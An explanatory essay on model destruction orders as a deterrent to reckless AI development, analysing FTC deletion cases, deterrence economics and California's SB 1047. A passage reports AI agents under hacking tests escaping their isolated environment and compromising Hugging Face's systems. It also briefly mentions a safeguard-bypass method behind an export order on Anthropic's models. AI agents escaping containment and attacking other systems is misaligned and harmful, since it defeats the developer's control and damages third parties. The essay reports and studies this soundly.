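# Would the threat of forced model destruction deter reckless AI development?

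## What a model destruction order does

A model destruction order is an order from a court or government agency that requires a company to permanently delete a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the United States consumer-protection agency, issued the first one in 2019 and has since used the remedy mainly against companies that trained models on data they had obtained or kept unlawfully. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024) treats "algorithmic disgorgement", "algorithmic destruction" and "model destruction" as synonyms, and some lawyers write "model deletion".

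A court or agency could also use a model destruction order to punish a developer, the company that trains and controls a model, for taking serious risks with other people's safety. Developers might take more care if they expected to lose their models for such conduct. How much they would lose depends on what a model is and what a developer still has after the model is destroyed.

### What training produces and what deletion leaves

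A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, software runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The largest models may have hundreds of billions of weights, and everything a trained model can do comes from their values.

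Finding good values for a model's weights is expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect, clean and filter the data. They then run the main phase of training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further phase uses less computing power and a lot of human labour to make the model useful. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the fullest legal study of model destruction orders, describes the weights as the primary asset that a developer gets for that money.

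A model's weights are stored as computer files, however, and anyone with access can copy them. Someone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training, which is why RAND, an American research institute, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in a 2024 report on protecting them from theft. A thief would still need the means to run them. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call a model by itself an inert artifact, which only experts with substantial computing resources can use until somebody builds a service around it.

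To delete a model, a developer has to erase every copy it controls, including backups and copies on rented servers. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez points out that an outsider cannot readily confirm the deletion. In two of the FTC cases Perez examines, the agency relied on a statement the company made under penalty of perjury.

A developer that complies in full still owns or rents its chips. It also keeps the training code, the training data (unless the order covers that too), and staff who know which methods worked and which didn't. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this know-how with weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object. The know-how is spread across researchers' hard drives, internal documents, conversations and memories. The paper is about theft, but the contrast matters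 just as much for punishment, because an order can't make researchers forget how they built a model.

The developer loses the trained model, the refinements made to it and the income from it. It also can no longer use the model to help train new ones. If the order is worded broadly enough, the developer may also lose derivative models, which are made by training the deleted model further or by training other models on its outputs. A well-funded developer faces a large expense and a delay, but one that cannot afford a second training run may go out of business.

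### Destruction, forfeiture, disgorgement and suspension

The law has other ways to take something from a developer, and discussions of model deletion often conflate them. To distinguish them, suppose a developer skips a month of safety testing to release a model before a rival does. The model cost $300 million to train, and the early release brought in $20 million of extra profit.

Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up the profit of the wrong, so the developer would pay $20 million and keep the model. Forfeiture would give the model to the state, which could sell it, run it or lock it away. The state would also have to make the developer delete its own copies, since otherwise the developer would lose nothing. A destruction order would leave nobody with the model. The developer would lose the $300 million it spent on training, and the state would gain no money. A suspension order would let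 the developer keep the weights but bar it from running the model or offering it to customers, so it would lose the income for as long as the order lasted.

A recent case shows that a suspension, unlike destruction, can be reversed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was an export control, but it had the effect of a suspension. As Perez recounts, Anthropic then trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order, and access returned in stages until 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. Had the government ordered Anthropic to delete the weights, there would have been no models to restore, even if the government had later decided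 that it had overreacted.

Wilf-Townsend cites a proposal by Jeremy Straub to avoid wasting models by opening them to public use instead of deleting them. This may suit a model built on misused photographs better than one that is itself dangerous. Wilf-Townsend also notes that the two sides in a private lawsuit can avoid the waste by bargaining. If the model is worth more to the defendant than its deletion is worth to the plaintiff, the defendant can pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. A public agency would find it harder to make that deal, because it would be selling permission to keep benefiting from a breach of the law. An agency's order against a reckless developer would therefore probably end in deletion.

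### Why "algorithmic disgorgement" is a misnomer

People confuse destruction with disgorgement largely because FTC officials promoted the remedy as "algorithmic disgorgement," on the principle that companies should not profit from illegally collected data. Wilf-Townsend argues that the name does not fit. In a disgorgement case, the court calculates the profit that came from the wrong and takes that amount. The FTC's deletion orders involve no such calculation and cover any model trained "in whole or in part" on the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule.

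Shakespeare's works, for example, come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers divide text. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would be about 0.000009 per cent of the total. If using his works had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to delete the whole model, although almost all of its value came from elsewhere. The name fits better when a small, specialised model gets most of its value from the tainted data. That was plausibly true in the FTC's first case, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users to build tools for targeting advertisements.

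The misnomer matters in practice because the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. In a 2025 review of Wilf-Townsend's article for the online law journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski points out that the FTC may still be able to order deletion if deletion is not really disgorgement. A deletion order demands no money and governs only what the company does from then on.

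The mismatch is wider for a reckless developer. All of its training data may be lawful, and the wrong may lie entirely in how it tested or released the model. In the invented case above, the developer gained $20 million from the wrong, and destruction would cost it fifteen times that. A court that wanted only to take away that gain would have no reason to order the weights destroyed.

The legal scholar Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's, offers a better description. Lee argues that the FTC has been using two remedies that happen to work in the same way. One responds to unlawful training data and resembles disgorgement. The other responds to the harm a model does in use and resembles a product recall, as when the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its unfair use of facial recognition. An order against a developer whose model endangers the public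 is closer to the recall. But a pattern of hazardous defects is enough to justify a recall, without proof that anybody behaved badly, whereas punishment for recklessness depends on what the developer knew.

### What counts as reckless

Lawyers place recklessness between negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A negligent person fails to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed, while a reckless person sees the danger and goes ahead. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states drew on for their criminal law, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Intending the harm is worse than recklessness, and so is acting knowingly, which under the code means being practically certain that harm will follow.

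The word "unjustifiable" matters because nearly everything in AI development carries some risk. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, gives the example of a surgeon, who may create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the operation serves a proper purpose. By the same reasoning, a developer is reckless when it goes ahead with training, testing or release despite knowing that this poses a serious and unjustified risk to others, not merely when it releases a model that might cause harm.

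An incident from July 2026 shows why the details of a destruction order matter. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. It meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate and escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

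Whether this was reckless depends on what the people who approved the test knew. If they had good grounds to think the test environment was sealed and missed a flaw in it, OpenAI was negligent at most. If an engineer had warned that the agents could get out, and a manager went ahead anyway to keep to a schedule, this was probably reckless. OpenAI could reply, like the surgeon, that a developer has to find out what hacking its models can do before it releases them. That is a good reason to run the test, but a much weaker reason to run it in an environment with a known leak.

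Courts do not apply the concept of recklessness consistently. *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, finds that courts in civil cases have failed to interpret it precisely for two hundred years. In some American states, a plaintiff need not prove that the defendant saw the danger, only that the defendant had reason to know the facts that created it. A developer deciding whether to go ahead with a doubtful test may therefore not know whether a court would consider that decision reckless.

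There is still good reason to tie the harshest sanctions to this state of mind, because a developer that does not know it is creating a danger cannot weigh that danger against the loss of its model. Wilf-Townsend would let a court count a defendant's culpability in favour of deletion even where the loss is out of proportion to the gain, because this gives people who know they may be about to break the law another reason to stop and spares those who acted in good faith from the heavier penalty.

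### Removing a danger and deterring others

A destruction order can serve two purposes. One is to stop a particular model from doing further harm, as prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses whether or not the sentence changes his mind. In criminal justice this is called incapacitation. The other purpose is deterrence, which means preventing conduct by threatening a sanction. An order could serve one purpose well and the other badly, and whether forced destruction would make AI developers less reckless is a question about deterrence.

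Suppose an agency orders the deletion of a model that turns out to have a dangerous defect, although its developer took every reasonable precaution. If no copies survive, the danger is gone, but other developers have learned only that precautions did not prevent the deletion. Now suppose the law threatens reckless developers with deletion, and they all respond by testing properly. The agency never has to order a deletion, and the threat has worked as well as it could. This also makes deterrence harder to observe. An inspector can at least look for surviving copies of a deleted model, but to measure deterrence, someone would have to find out what unpunished developers decided not to do.

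For the gravest harms, the threat of destruction matters more than the destruction itself, because only the threat can help prevent the first catastrophe. Perez observes that courts and agencies mostly order a stop after an incident, and that they are least equipped to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Deleting the model a month later might still prevent a second one.

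The case for threatening the model itself comes largely from disputes over data. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, argues that a rule of "delete if caught" deters too little if it covers only the source files, because the company keeps the ability it gained from them. Similarly, a developer that takes a safety shortcut keeps the benefit if it pays a modest fine and goes on selling the model. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a large enough fine could deter as well as deletion does, but sees no particular reason to expect existing damages rules to produce one.

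A threat can also deter too much. Wilf-Townsend points out that under the FTC's current wording, a developer could lose its main models for unlawfully using one 500-word blog post, and that investing in large models would make little sense under such a rule. A threat of destruction for recklessness would have the same fault if careful developers feared it as much as careless ones did. To work, it must change the decision of a developer that knows it is about to take a serious and unjustified risk, while leaving a developer that has taken proper care with little to fear.

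## How the threat enters a developer's decision

The developer in the earlier example gained $20 million by skipping a month of testing, but put at risk a model that had cost $300 million to train. The developer loses the model only if a court or agency orders its destruction. If the chance of an order is one in a hundred, the developer is risking an average loss of $3 million to gain $20 million.

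The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, analysed offending as a choice of this kind. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders need not have unusual motives on this view, only different gains and costs. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the work that followed and express the choice as an inequality: someone who cares only about average gains and losses breaks the law if the gain exceeds the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. For a developer facing a destruction order, the threat deters when

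p × S > G

Here p is the chance that reckless development leads to an order, S is the loss the order would cause, and G is the gain from cutting corners. Lawyers and economists call p × S the expected sanction. G includes only the profit beyond what careful work would have earned, since a careful developer would also have a model to sell.

The value of p depends on what can trigger an order. Suppose a reckless test has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If agencies order destruction only after disasters, p cannot exceed 0.01, and the threat would deter a developer that gains $2 billion from the test only if the developer expected destruction to cost it more than $200 billion. If an agency can also act against the test itself, p is the chance that the agency discovers the test and proves its case, which could be much higher.

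Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with a substandard chemical tank that has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A $1 million penalty that is sure to be imposed for using the tank gives the owner as much reason to replace it as a $10 million penalty imposed only if it ruptures, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay the smaller sum.

### What an order would cost

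It is tempting to set S equal to the whole value of the model. But a developer that keeps its chips, code, data and staff can train another one. What it loses is the cost of doing so, plus the profit it misses in the meantime:

S = C + πT

C is the cost of retraining, π is the monthly profit from the model, and T is the rebuild time, the months the developer needs to regain an equivalent model. Monthly profit is the income from the model minus the cost of running it and minus what the developer could still earn by offering customers an older model. It can be positive even if heavy research spending makes the developer lose money overall.

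Suppose, for illustration, that a developer skips safety work and releases a model four months early. The model brings in $0.5 billion a month, so G is $2 billion. Retraining would cost $1 billion. If the developer could rebuild in three months, S would be $2.5 billion, and the threat would deter only if p were above 0.8. If rebuilding took twelve months, S would be $7 billion, and p would only need to exceed about 0.29.

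| Rebuild time | Loss from the order | Chance of an order needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $2 billion | no chance is high enough |
| 3 months | $2.5 billion | above 0.8 |
| 6 months | $4 billion | above 0.5 |
| 12 months | $7 billion | above about 0.29 |
| 24 months | $13 billion | above about 0.15 |

Retraining costs as much as the model earns in two months. A three-month rebuild adds three months of lost profit, so a destruction order would cost the developer five months of profit, compared with the four it gained. If the rebuild took two months or less, the order would not deter the developer even if it were certain to come. Rebuilding speed is therefore among the most important facts about the threat.

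S also has an upper limit, because a developer would not spend a year and $1 billion rebuilding a model it was about to replace. If a successor were due in four months, the order would cost at most four months of profit, or $2 billion, unless the developer needed the old model to finish the new one.

Delay weakens the threat of destruction more than it weakens the threat of a fine. A $7 billion fine is still $7 billion after two years of litigation, but by then the developer may have stopped using the model and so would lose less if it were destroyed.

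### Why economists prefer fines

A $7 billion fine would cost the developer as much as a destruction order followed by a twelve-month rebuild. Economists prefer the fine because somebody receives the money. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer that costs society nothing except the expense of collecting it. Becker compares punishments by dividing their cost to society by their cost to the offender. This ratio is about zero for a fine but more than one for prison, because the public pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner suffers.

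Destruction resembles prison in this respect. The developer uses up another $1 billion of computing power and labour to retrain the model, but the retraining gives nobody anything they did not already have. Customers also go without the model in the meantime. Some of the lost profit goes to rivals that serve those customers instead, so society loses less than the developer does.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a court should not add a prison sentence unless the fine is already the most the offender can pay. If the offender could pay more, the court could raise the fine and shorten the sentence, deterring just as well at lower cost. Applied to AI, this would reserve destruction for cases where the largest fine a developer could pay was too small to deter it.

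A fine can also scale with the harm. If a violation does $10 billion of harm and the state punishes one violator in four, Polinsky and Shavell's formula divides the harm by the probability of punishment, which gives a fine of $40 billion. The expected fine then equals the harm, so only people who gain more than the harm will go ahead. Destruction, by contrast, costs the developer C + πT no matter how many people its recklessness endangered.

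The objection about waste is weaker when the model is dangerous, because deleting it removes a hazard. The objection also applies only when a court or agency orders destruction. Polinsky and Shavell show that sanctions that are costly to impose work better under rules that punish fault than under rules that punish all harm, because people can avoid the sanction by taking care. A rule against recklessness punishes fault, so if the threat deterred all reckless development, no model would have to be destroyed.

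### The case for taking the model

Supporters of model deletion reply that actual fines are too small to work as the theory requires. In a 2023 CyberScoop article, *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?*, former FTC adviser Meredith Whittaker said that large technology companies spend $5 million on staff T-shirts that don't fit, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is".

A developer that expects a small fine can budget for it as it does for electricity or wages. *Position* calls this moral hazard, because taking data without permission becomes a rational strategy if the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence. By the same reasoning, a developer will skip $100 million of safety testing if it expects to pay only $50 million for doing so.

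A larger fine would solve only part of the problem. If it covered only past conduct, the company would still have good reason to keep using the model. Wilf-Townsend adds that the model can also help the company train later ones. *Position* makes a comparison with trade-secret law, citing a 1990 case in which a US court accepted that an injunction could be appropriate to cancel the "head start" a company had gained by misusing secrets. A developer that released a model recklessly may also have a head start, which includes customers, practical experience and the model itself.

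Regulators also struggle to work out how large a fine must be to deter a developer. Wilf-Townsend cites FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra's dissent in a 2019 case against YouTube, which discussed this difficulty for large companies whose misconduct is part of a lucrative business. Deletion avoids some of that calculation because a developer with a more profitable model automatically loses more. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, and two co-authors called deletion "an innovative and promising remedy".

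The threat might also change how companies work day to day. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told CyberScoop that the threat forces companies to track which data went into which model. If a company's records are poor, an agency is likely to make it delete too much. Similarly, a developer that feared a deletion order for recklessness would have reason to keep proof of its safety tests.

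Becker answered the complaint that fines let offenders buy the right to commit a crime by arguing that every punishment is a price. The price of stealing a car, in Becker's example, might be six months in jail. In the same way, C + πT is the price of recklessness under a threat of destruction, and a developer will risk paying it if G is large enough or p small enough. The supporters' best point is therefore that destruction ends the use of the model at once, whereas a fine leaves the company free to keep using it unless the agency also forbids that.

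Their argument is weaker for recklessness than for unlawful data. A company that trained on unlawful data usually has to delete the data as well, and may have no lawful way to build an equivalent model, so rebuilding could take a very long time. A developer that skipped its safety tests can retrain the same model on the same lawful data. Even if Whittaker is right that the money is in the models, this developer loses that money only until it has trained a replacement.

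### When every violation brings the maximum

A sanction severe enough to stop most developers can give the others a reason to behave worse. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1974; first published 1970) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. The incentive to choose a smaller offence over a larger one is called marginal deterrence. It disappears when every offence brings the same punishment with the same probability.

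Suppose a developer can take a small shortcut worth $0.5 billion or a much more dangerous one worth $2 billion. Each carries a 25 per cent chance of a destruction order that would cost $7 billion, an expected loss of $1.75 billion. On average, the developer would lose $1.25 billion by taking the small shortcut and gain $0.25 billion by taking the dangerous one, so it takes the dangerous one. Now suppose the small shortcut instead carries a 25 per cent chance of a $0.8 billion fine, an expected loss of $0.2 billion. The developer would then gain $0.3 billion on average from the small shortcut, so it prefers that one.

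The drawback of the lighter penalty is that a developer with no opportunity to take the dangerous shortcut now takes the small one, when it would previously have taken neither. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that if the penalty for a lesser offence is low enough to steer offenders away from a worse one, it may be too low to prevent the lesser offence.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the steepness of penalties. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined data on a representative sample of US prison inmates with state laws and enforcement costs over 50 years. They found that steeper penalties went with less severe crimes. This is a correlation among people already in prison, so it only modestly supports a prediction about companies.

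An agency could preserve marginal deterrence by reserving destruction for the worst conduct and using fines or suspensions for lesser offences. It could also vary the scope of an order, sparing derivative models in less serious cases, or investigate the most dangerous practices more intensively so that developers who engage in them are more likely to be caught.

After a violation, a developer that expects to lose its model whatever it does next has little reason to stop a dangerous test or warn anyone about it. It also has a reason to hide near misses, incidents that reveal a serious danger without causing serious harm. OpenAI itself traced the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. A developer in that position would have good reason not to investigate if finding the source meant certain destruction of its model.

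Polinsky and Shavell suggest a small discount for offenders who report themselves. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $100. An offender who can confess and pay $99 will do so, and the discount makes the offence barely more attractive. For the developer with a twelve-month rebuild, a 40 per cent chance of destruction means an expected loss of $2.8 billion. A guaranteed five-month suspension in return for reporting would cost it $2.5 billion. The developer would lose less by reporting than by staying silent, but still more than the $2 billion the shortcut is worth.

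### When courts make mistakes

Courts will sometimes clear a reckless developer and sometimes punish a careful one. Wrongful acquittals plainly weaken the threat. Wrongful convictions weaken it too, because a developer gains less by being careful if careful developers also lose their models. With both kinds of error, the condition given by Polinsky and Shavell becomes

(1 − a − c) × p × S > G

In this version p is the chance that the developer's conduct comes before a court, a is the chance that the court clears a reckless developer, and c is the chance that it punishes a careful one.

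In the twelve-month rebuild example, S is $7 billion. If half of all developers come before a court and it makes no errors, a reckless developer's expected sanction is $3.5 billion, more than the $2 billion gain from recklessness. If the court instead clears 20 per cent of the reckless developers it tries and punishes 25 per cent of the careful ones, a reckless developer expects to lose $2.8 billion and a careful one $0.875 billion. Being careful then saves only $1.925 billion, less than the $2 billion gain, so recklessness pays. This assumes that careful and reckless developers are equally likely to end up in court. If reckless ones have more accidents and so attract more investigations, errors weaken deterrence less.

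The careful developer's expected loss of $0.875 billion creates a problem that economists call overdeterrence. A developer might abandon a useful model or spend more on precautions than the danger justifies. Polinsky and Shavell report that people often have reason to exceed the legal standard to lower the risk that a court will wrongly find them at fault.

Some excess caution might be welcome in a field that could cause very large harms. An extra month of testing, for example, could reveal a danger. But sending every internal warning to a lawyer before anyone else can read it would protect only the company.

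The definition of recklessness adds to this problem. A developer is reckless only if it knows of the danger, so it can lower its legal risk by learning less about its own models. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Arlen on a similar incentive for companies to avoid monitoring their employees, because reporting what they find could make the companies liable. A threat of destruction would need to come with a duty to test, so that developers could not use ignorance as a defence.

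### Certainty and severity

In the original inequality, halving p and doubling S leaves the expected sanction unchanged. Because enforcement costs money, the best policy under the simplest version of the theory is to catch few offenders and punish them as heavily as possible. The threat of model destruction looks like such a policy, since the sanction is severe and a government would rarely use it.

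But S cannot grow without limit. If the chance of an order is 5 per cent, S would have to exceed $40 billion to deter the developer from taking a shortcut worth $2 billion. With the same retraining cost and monthly profit as before, rebuilding the model would have to take 78 months, or six and a half years. Few developers would expect to earn money from the same model for that long.

Researchers who study crime also find that, in practice, certainty deters more than severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later essay *Deterrence* attributes the effect to the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows. Tyler (2024) reviews the literature and ranks the likelihood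 of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

Becker explains such a pattern by proposing that offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk is less troubled by a small chance of a terrible loss than by a large chance of a moderate one, when the average loss is the same.

Most of this research concerns individuals. Evidence on companies is thinner, but it does not favour relying on severity alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime to compare changes in the law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies on its own, and its effect was inconsistent across studies, while combinations had a consistent effect. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay responding to that analysis, singles out more frequent inspections as particularly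 important.

Companies may not know what they risk. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij writes that research in corporate settings shows offenders do not recognise major enforcement cases and do not know how certain or severe punishment is. This probably applies less to the leading AI developers, because they are few, employ many lawyers, and would all hear within hours if a government destroyed a rival's best model. Until that happens, though, they have to guess at p.

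No study in this literature tested the threat of destroying an advanced AI model, so severity might matter more here than it does with ordinary corporate penalties. Even so, the findings suggest that a government with a limited budget would deter more by inspecting developers often than by making its orders broader. Inspections would also help an agency act quickly enough to reach a model before its developer replaces it.

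### Where executives may depart from the calculation

The inequality treats a developer as a single person who gains and loses money. But executives make the decision, and their personal stakes can differ from the company's. An executive who owns 2 per cent of the shares takes 2 per cent of both the gain and the loss, which leaves the comparison unchanged. But one with a bonus for launching this year collects it immediately and may have left by the time a destruction order is issued.

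Polinsky and Shavell note that companies cannot always control their employees by threatening to cut their pay or fire them, and that the threat of prison may then be worthwhile even when the company could pay the whole fine.

Losing the model could ruin a founder whose wealth is nearly all in the company, and someone who fears ruin will give up more than the average loss to avoid that risk. In Becker's theory, people who dislike risk respond more to a rise in severity than to an equal percentage rise in probability, the reverse of what criminologists usually find. The threat of destruction might therefore deter a cautious founder more than p × S suggests.

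Optimism weakens the threat. In the case of the twelve-month rebuild, an executive who thinks the chance of an order is a third of its true value will be deterred only when the true chance is above about 86 per cent, instead of 29 per cent. If orders follow only actual harm, an executive who underestimates how dangerous the model is will also underestimate the chance of losing it.

A sense of mission can be stronger than either. Becker's theory counts an offender's "psychic" income as well as money. An executive may believe that releasing a model early will save lives or keep a less scrupulous company from getting ahead. If that belief is worth as much to the executive as another $3 billion of profit, G rises to $5 billion and the twelve-month rebuild deters only when p is above 0.71. If the belief is worth $5 billion or more, no probability is high enough to deter the release.

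However, an executive with a mission would also mind losing the model more. Someone who cared only about time would compare the four months gained by cutting corners with the chance of losing twelve months, and would hold back if that chance was more than one in three. A fine the company could easily pay would hardly matter to such a person, because it would not delay the work.

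## The orders made so far, and the chance of one against a leading developer

In the example of the twelve-month rebuild, the threat works only if the developer believes that the chance of a destruction order, p, is above 29 per cent. No court or agency has yet ordered a developer to destroy a model for reckless development, so p cannot be calculated from similar cases. It has to be estimated from how regulators have used destruction orders for other wrongs, whether any law would let them do so for reckless development, and how judges and prosecutors treat companies that many people depend on.

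### Ten orders over misused data

Wilf-Townsend names ten companies that the FTC ordered between 2019 and January 2025 to delete models or similar products. Three of them, X-Mode Social, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, dealt in location data. The table shows the other seven.

| Company | The wrong | What it had to delete besides data | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Harvested Facebook users' data by deception | All work product, including algorithms | Bankrupt; did not respond |
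| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Models and algorithms built from users' photos and videos | App defunct; settled |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' permission | Algorithms derived from the data | Settled; paid $1.5 million |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on them without consent | Models and algorithms derived from the videos | Owned by Amazon; settled; paid $5.8 million |
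| Edmodo, 2023 | Broke the law on children's data | Models and algorithms built with the data | Education technology company; settled |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Models and algorithms derived from customers' images | Pharmacy chain; settled |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after claiming its products would block tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on the data | Security software company; settled; paid $16.5 million |

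Nine of the ten companies settled. The tenth, Cambridge Analytica, declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so it waived its right to contest the charges (FTC, 2019). The first model destruction order was therefore uncontested, and it applied to a company that no longer had a business to protect.

The FTC treated Facebook, the much larger company in the same scandal, differently. Facebook had given Cambridge Analytica access to the data despite promising to keep users' information private. In its Cambridge Analytica opinion, the FTC noted that Facebook had agreed to a $5 billion penalty and substantial changes in its operations. But as Wilf-Townsend points out, the agency did not make Facebook give up technology it had built with misused data. Commissioner Chopra later called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

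The Everalbum order probably hurt its target more than the Cambridge Analytica order did. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the company had moved from its photo app to a facial-recognition business called Paravision, so the models it had to delete were close to the core of its remaining business.

Amazon has faced forced model deletion only through its subsidiary Ring, which had to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, except where deletion was technically infeasible. In the same year, the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train Alexa, its voice assistant. Wilf-Townsend notes that the order in that case did not require Amazon to delete its existing models and only restricted what it could train on in future. According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly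 found over several years that it was failing to delete location data when customers asked, and each time failed to correct the problem. Amazon kept its models even though the alleged conduct is close to the conscious disregard that defines recklessness.

None of the ten orders punished a company for building something dangerous. The Rite Aid case comes closest, because the company's system harmed people in its shops. But Rite Aid was a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to catch shoplifters, and its models were nothing like a general-purpose system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

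The FTC might be able to use the same power against recklessness. It can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and a developer that publicly promised to test its models and then skipped the tests may have deceived its customers. It is unknown how a court would respond. Wilf-Townsend found that nobody had challenged the FTC's authority to order deletion, so the agency had never had to identify a specific legal basis for it. A small company, or one with an old model to delete, may find settling cheaper than a trial, but a developer that stood to lose $7 billion would have good reason to fight the order in court.

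### The retreat since 2025

The FTC finalised the Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics orders in January 2025, a week before a new president took office, and has since moved away from the remedy. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel "any that unduly burden AI innovation", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

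The first order the FTC reversed was its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI tool for drafting product reviews. The FTC had argued that the tool produced fake reviews. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the reversal came on 22 December 2025 and that the agency now considered its original complaint legally inadequate.

In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion either. On the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions "are viewed as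 the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

Clarifai told the FTC and a Democratic member of Congress in April that it had deleted the 3 million photos anyway, along with every model trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak, so political pressure may have led to the deletion. The photos were twelve years old, however, and Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If it had already replaced them, deleting them did it very little harm. The FTC had opened its investigation in 2019, after a newspaper article, and took more than six years to finish. A leading developer is unlikely to depend on the same model for that long.

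The agency's recent AI cases mostly concern false advertising. It ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, according to the FTC. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an "active listening" marketing service. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed policy under which companies that alter a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could face federal action for deception.

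The FTC, which has the most experience of ordering companies to destroy models, is therefore unlikely to order a leading developer to do so soon. That could change with its leadership, since it often ordered deletion under Lina Khan, who chaired it until January 2025. A developer that takes a serious risk today can't know who will run the FTC in three years, but it can be fairly sure that it will be selling a newer model by then.

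### Laws written for dangerous models

The closest precedent for destroying a model on safety grounds is a clause that never became law, in the July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a developer broke these rules, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to "delete the covered model and any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer".

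A court could make such an order only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. This was a low threshold. The bill's safety duties concerned "critical harms" such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, but the deletion clause set no minimum for property damage. Because an imminent risk was enough, the attorney general would not have had to wait for a disaster, and p could have been much higher than the chance of a disaster. The clause required a breach of the safety duties but not proof of recklessness, so a developer could have lost its model through carelessness.

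The same version capped the fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30 per cent. If the developer in the running example spent its whole $1 billion on computing power, its first fine could not have exceeded $100 million, while a destruction order would have cost it $7 billion.

Another clause of SB 1047 dealt with developers that might use subsidiaries to avoid liability. Suppose a parent company put its model in a subsidiary with no other assets. A court could order the subsidiary to delete its copy and pay a fine, but the parent might keep another copy and the profits. The clause would have required courts to disregard such a structure if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" set it up to limit liability and it would frustrate penalties or orders. Each company in the group would then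 have been fully liable.

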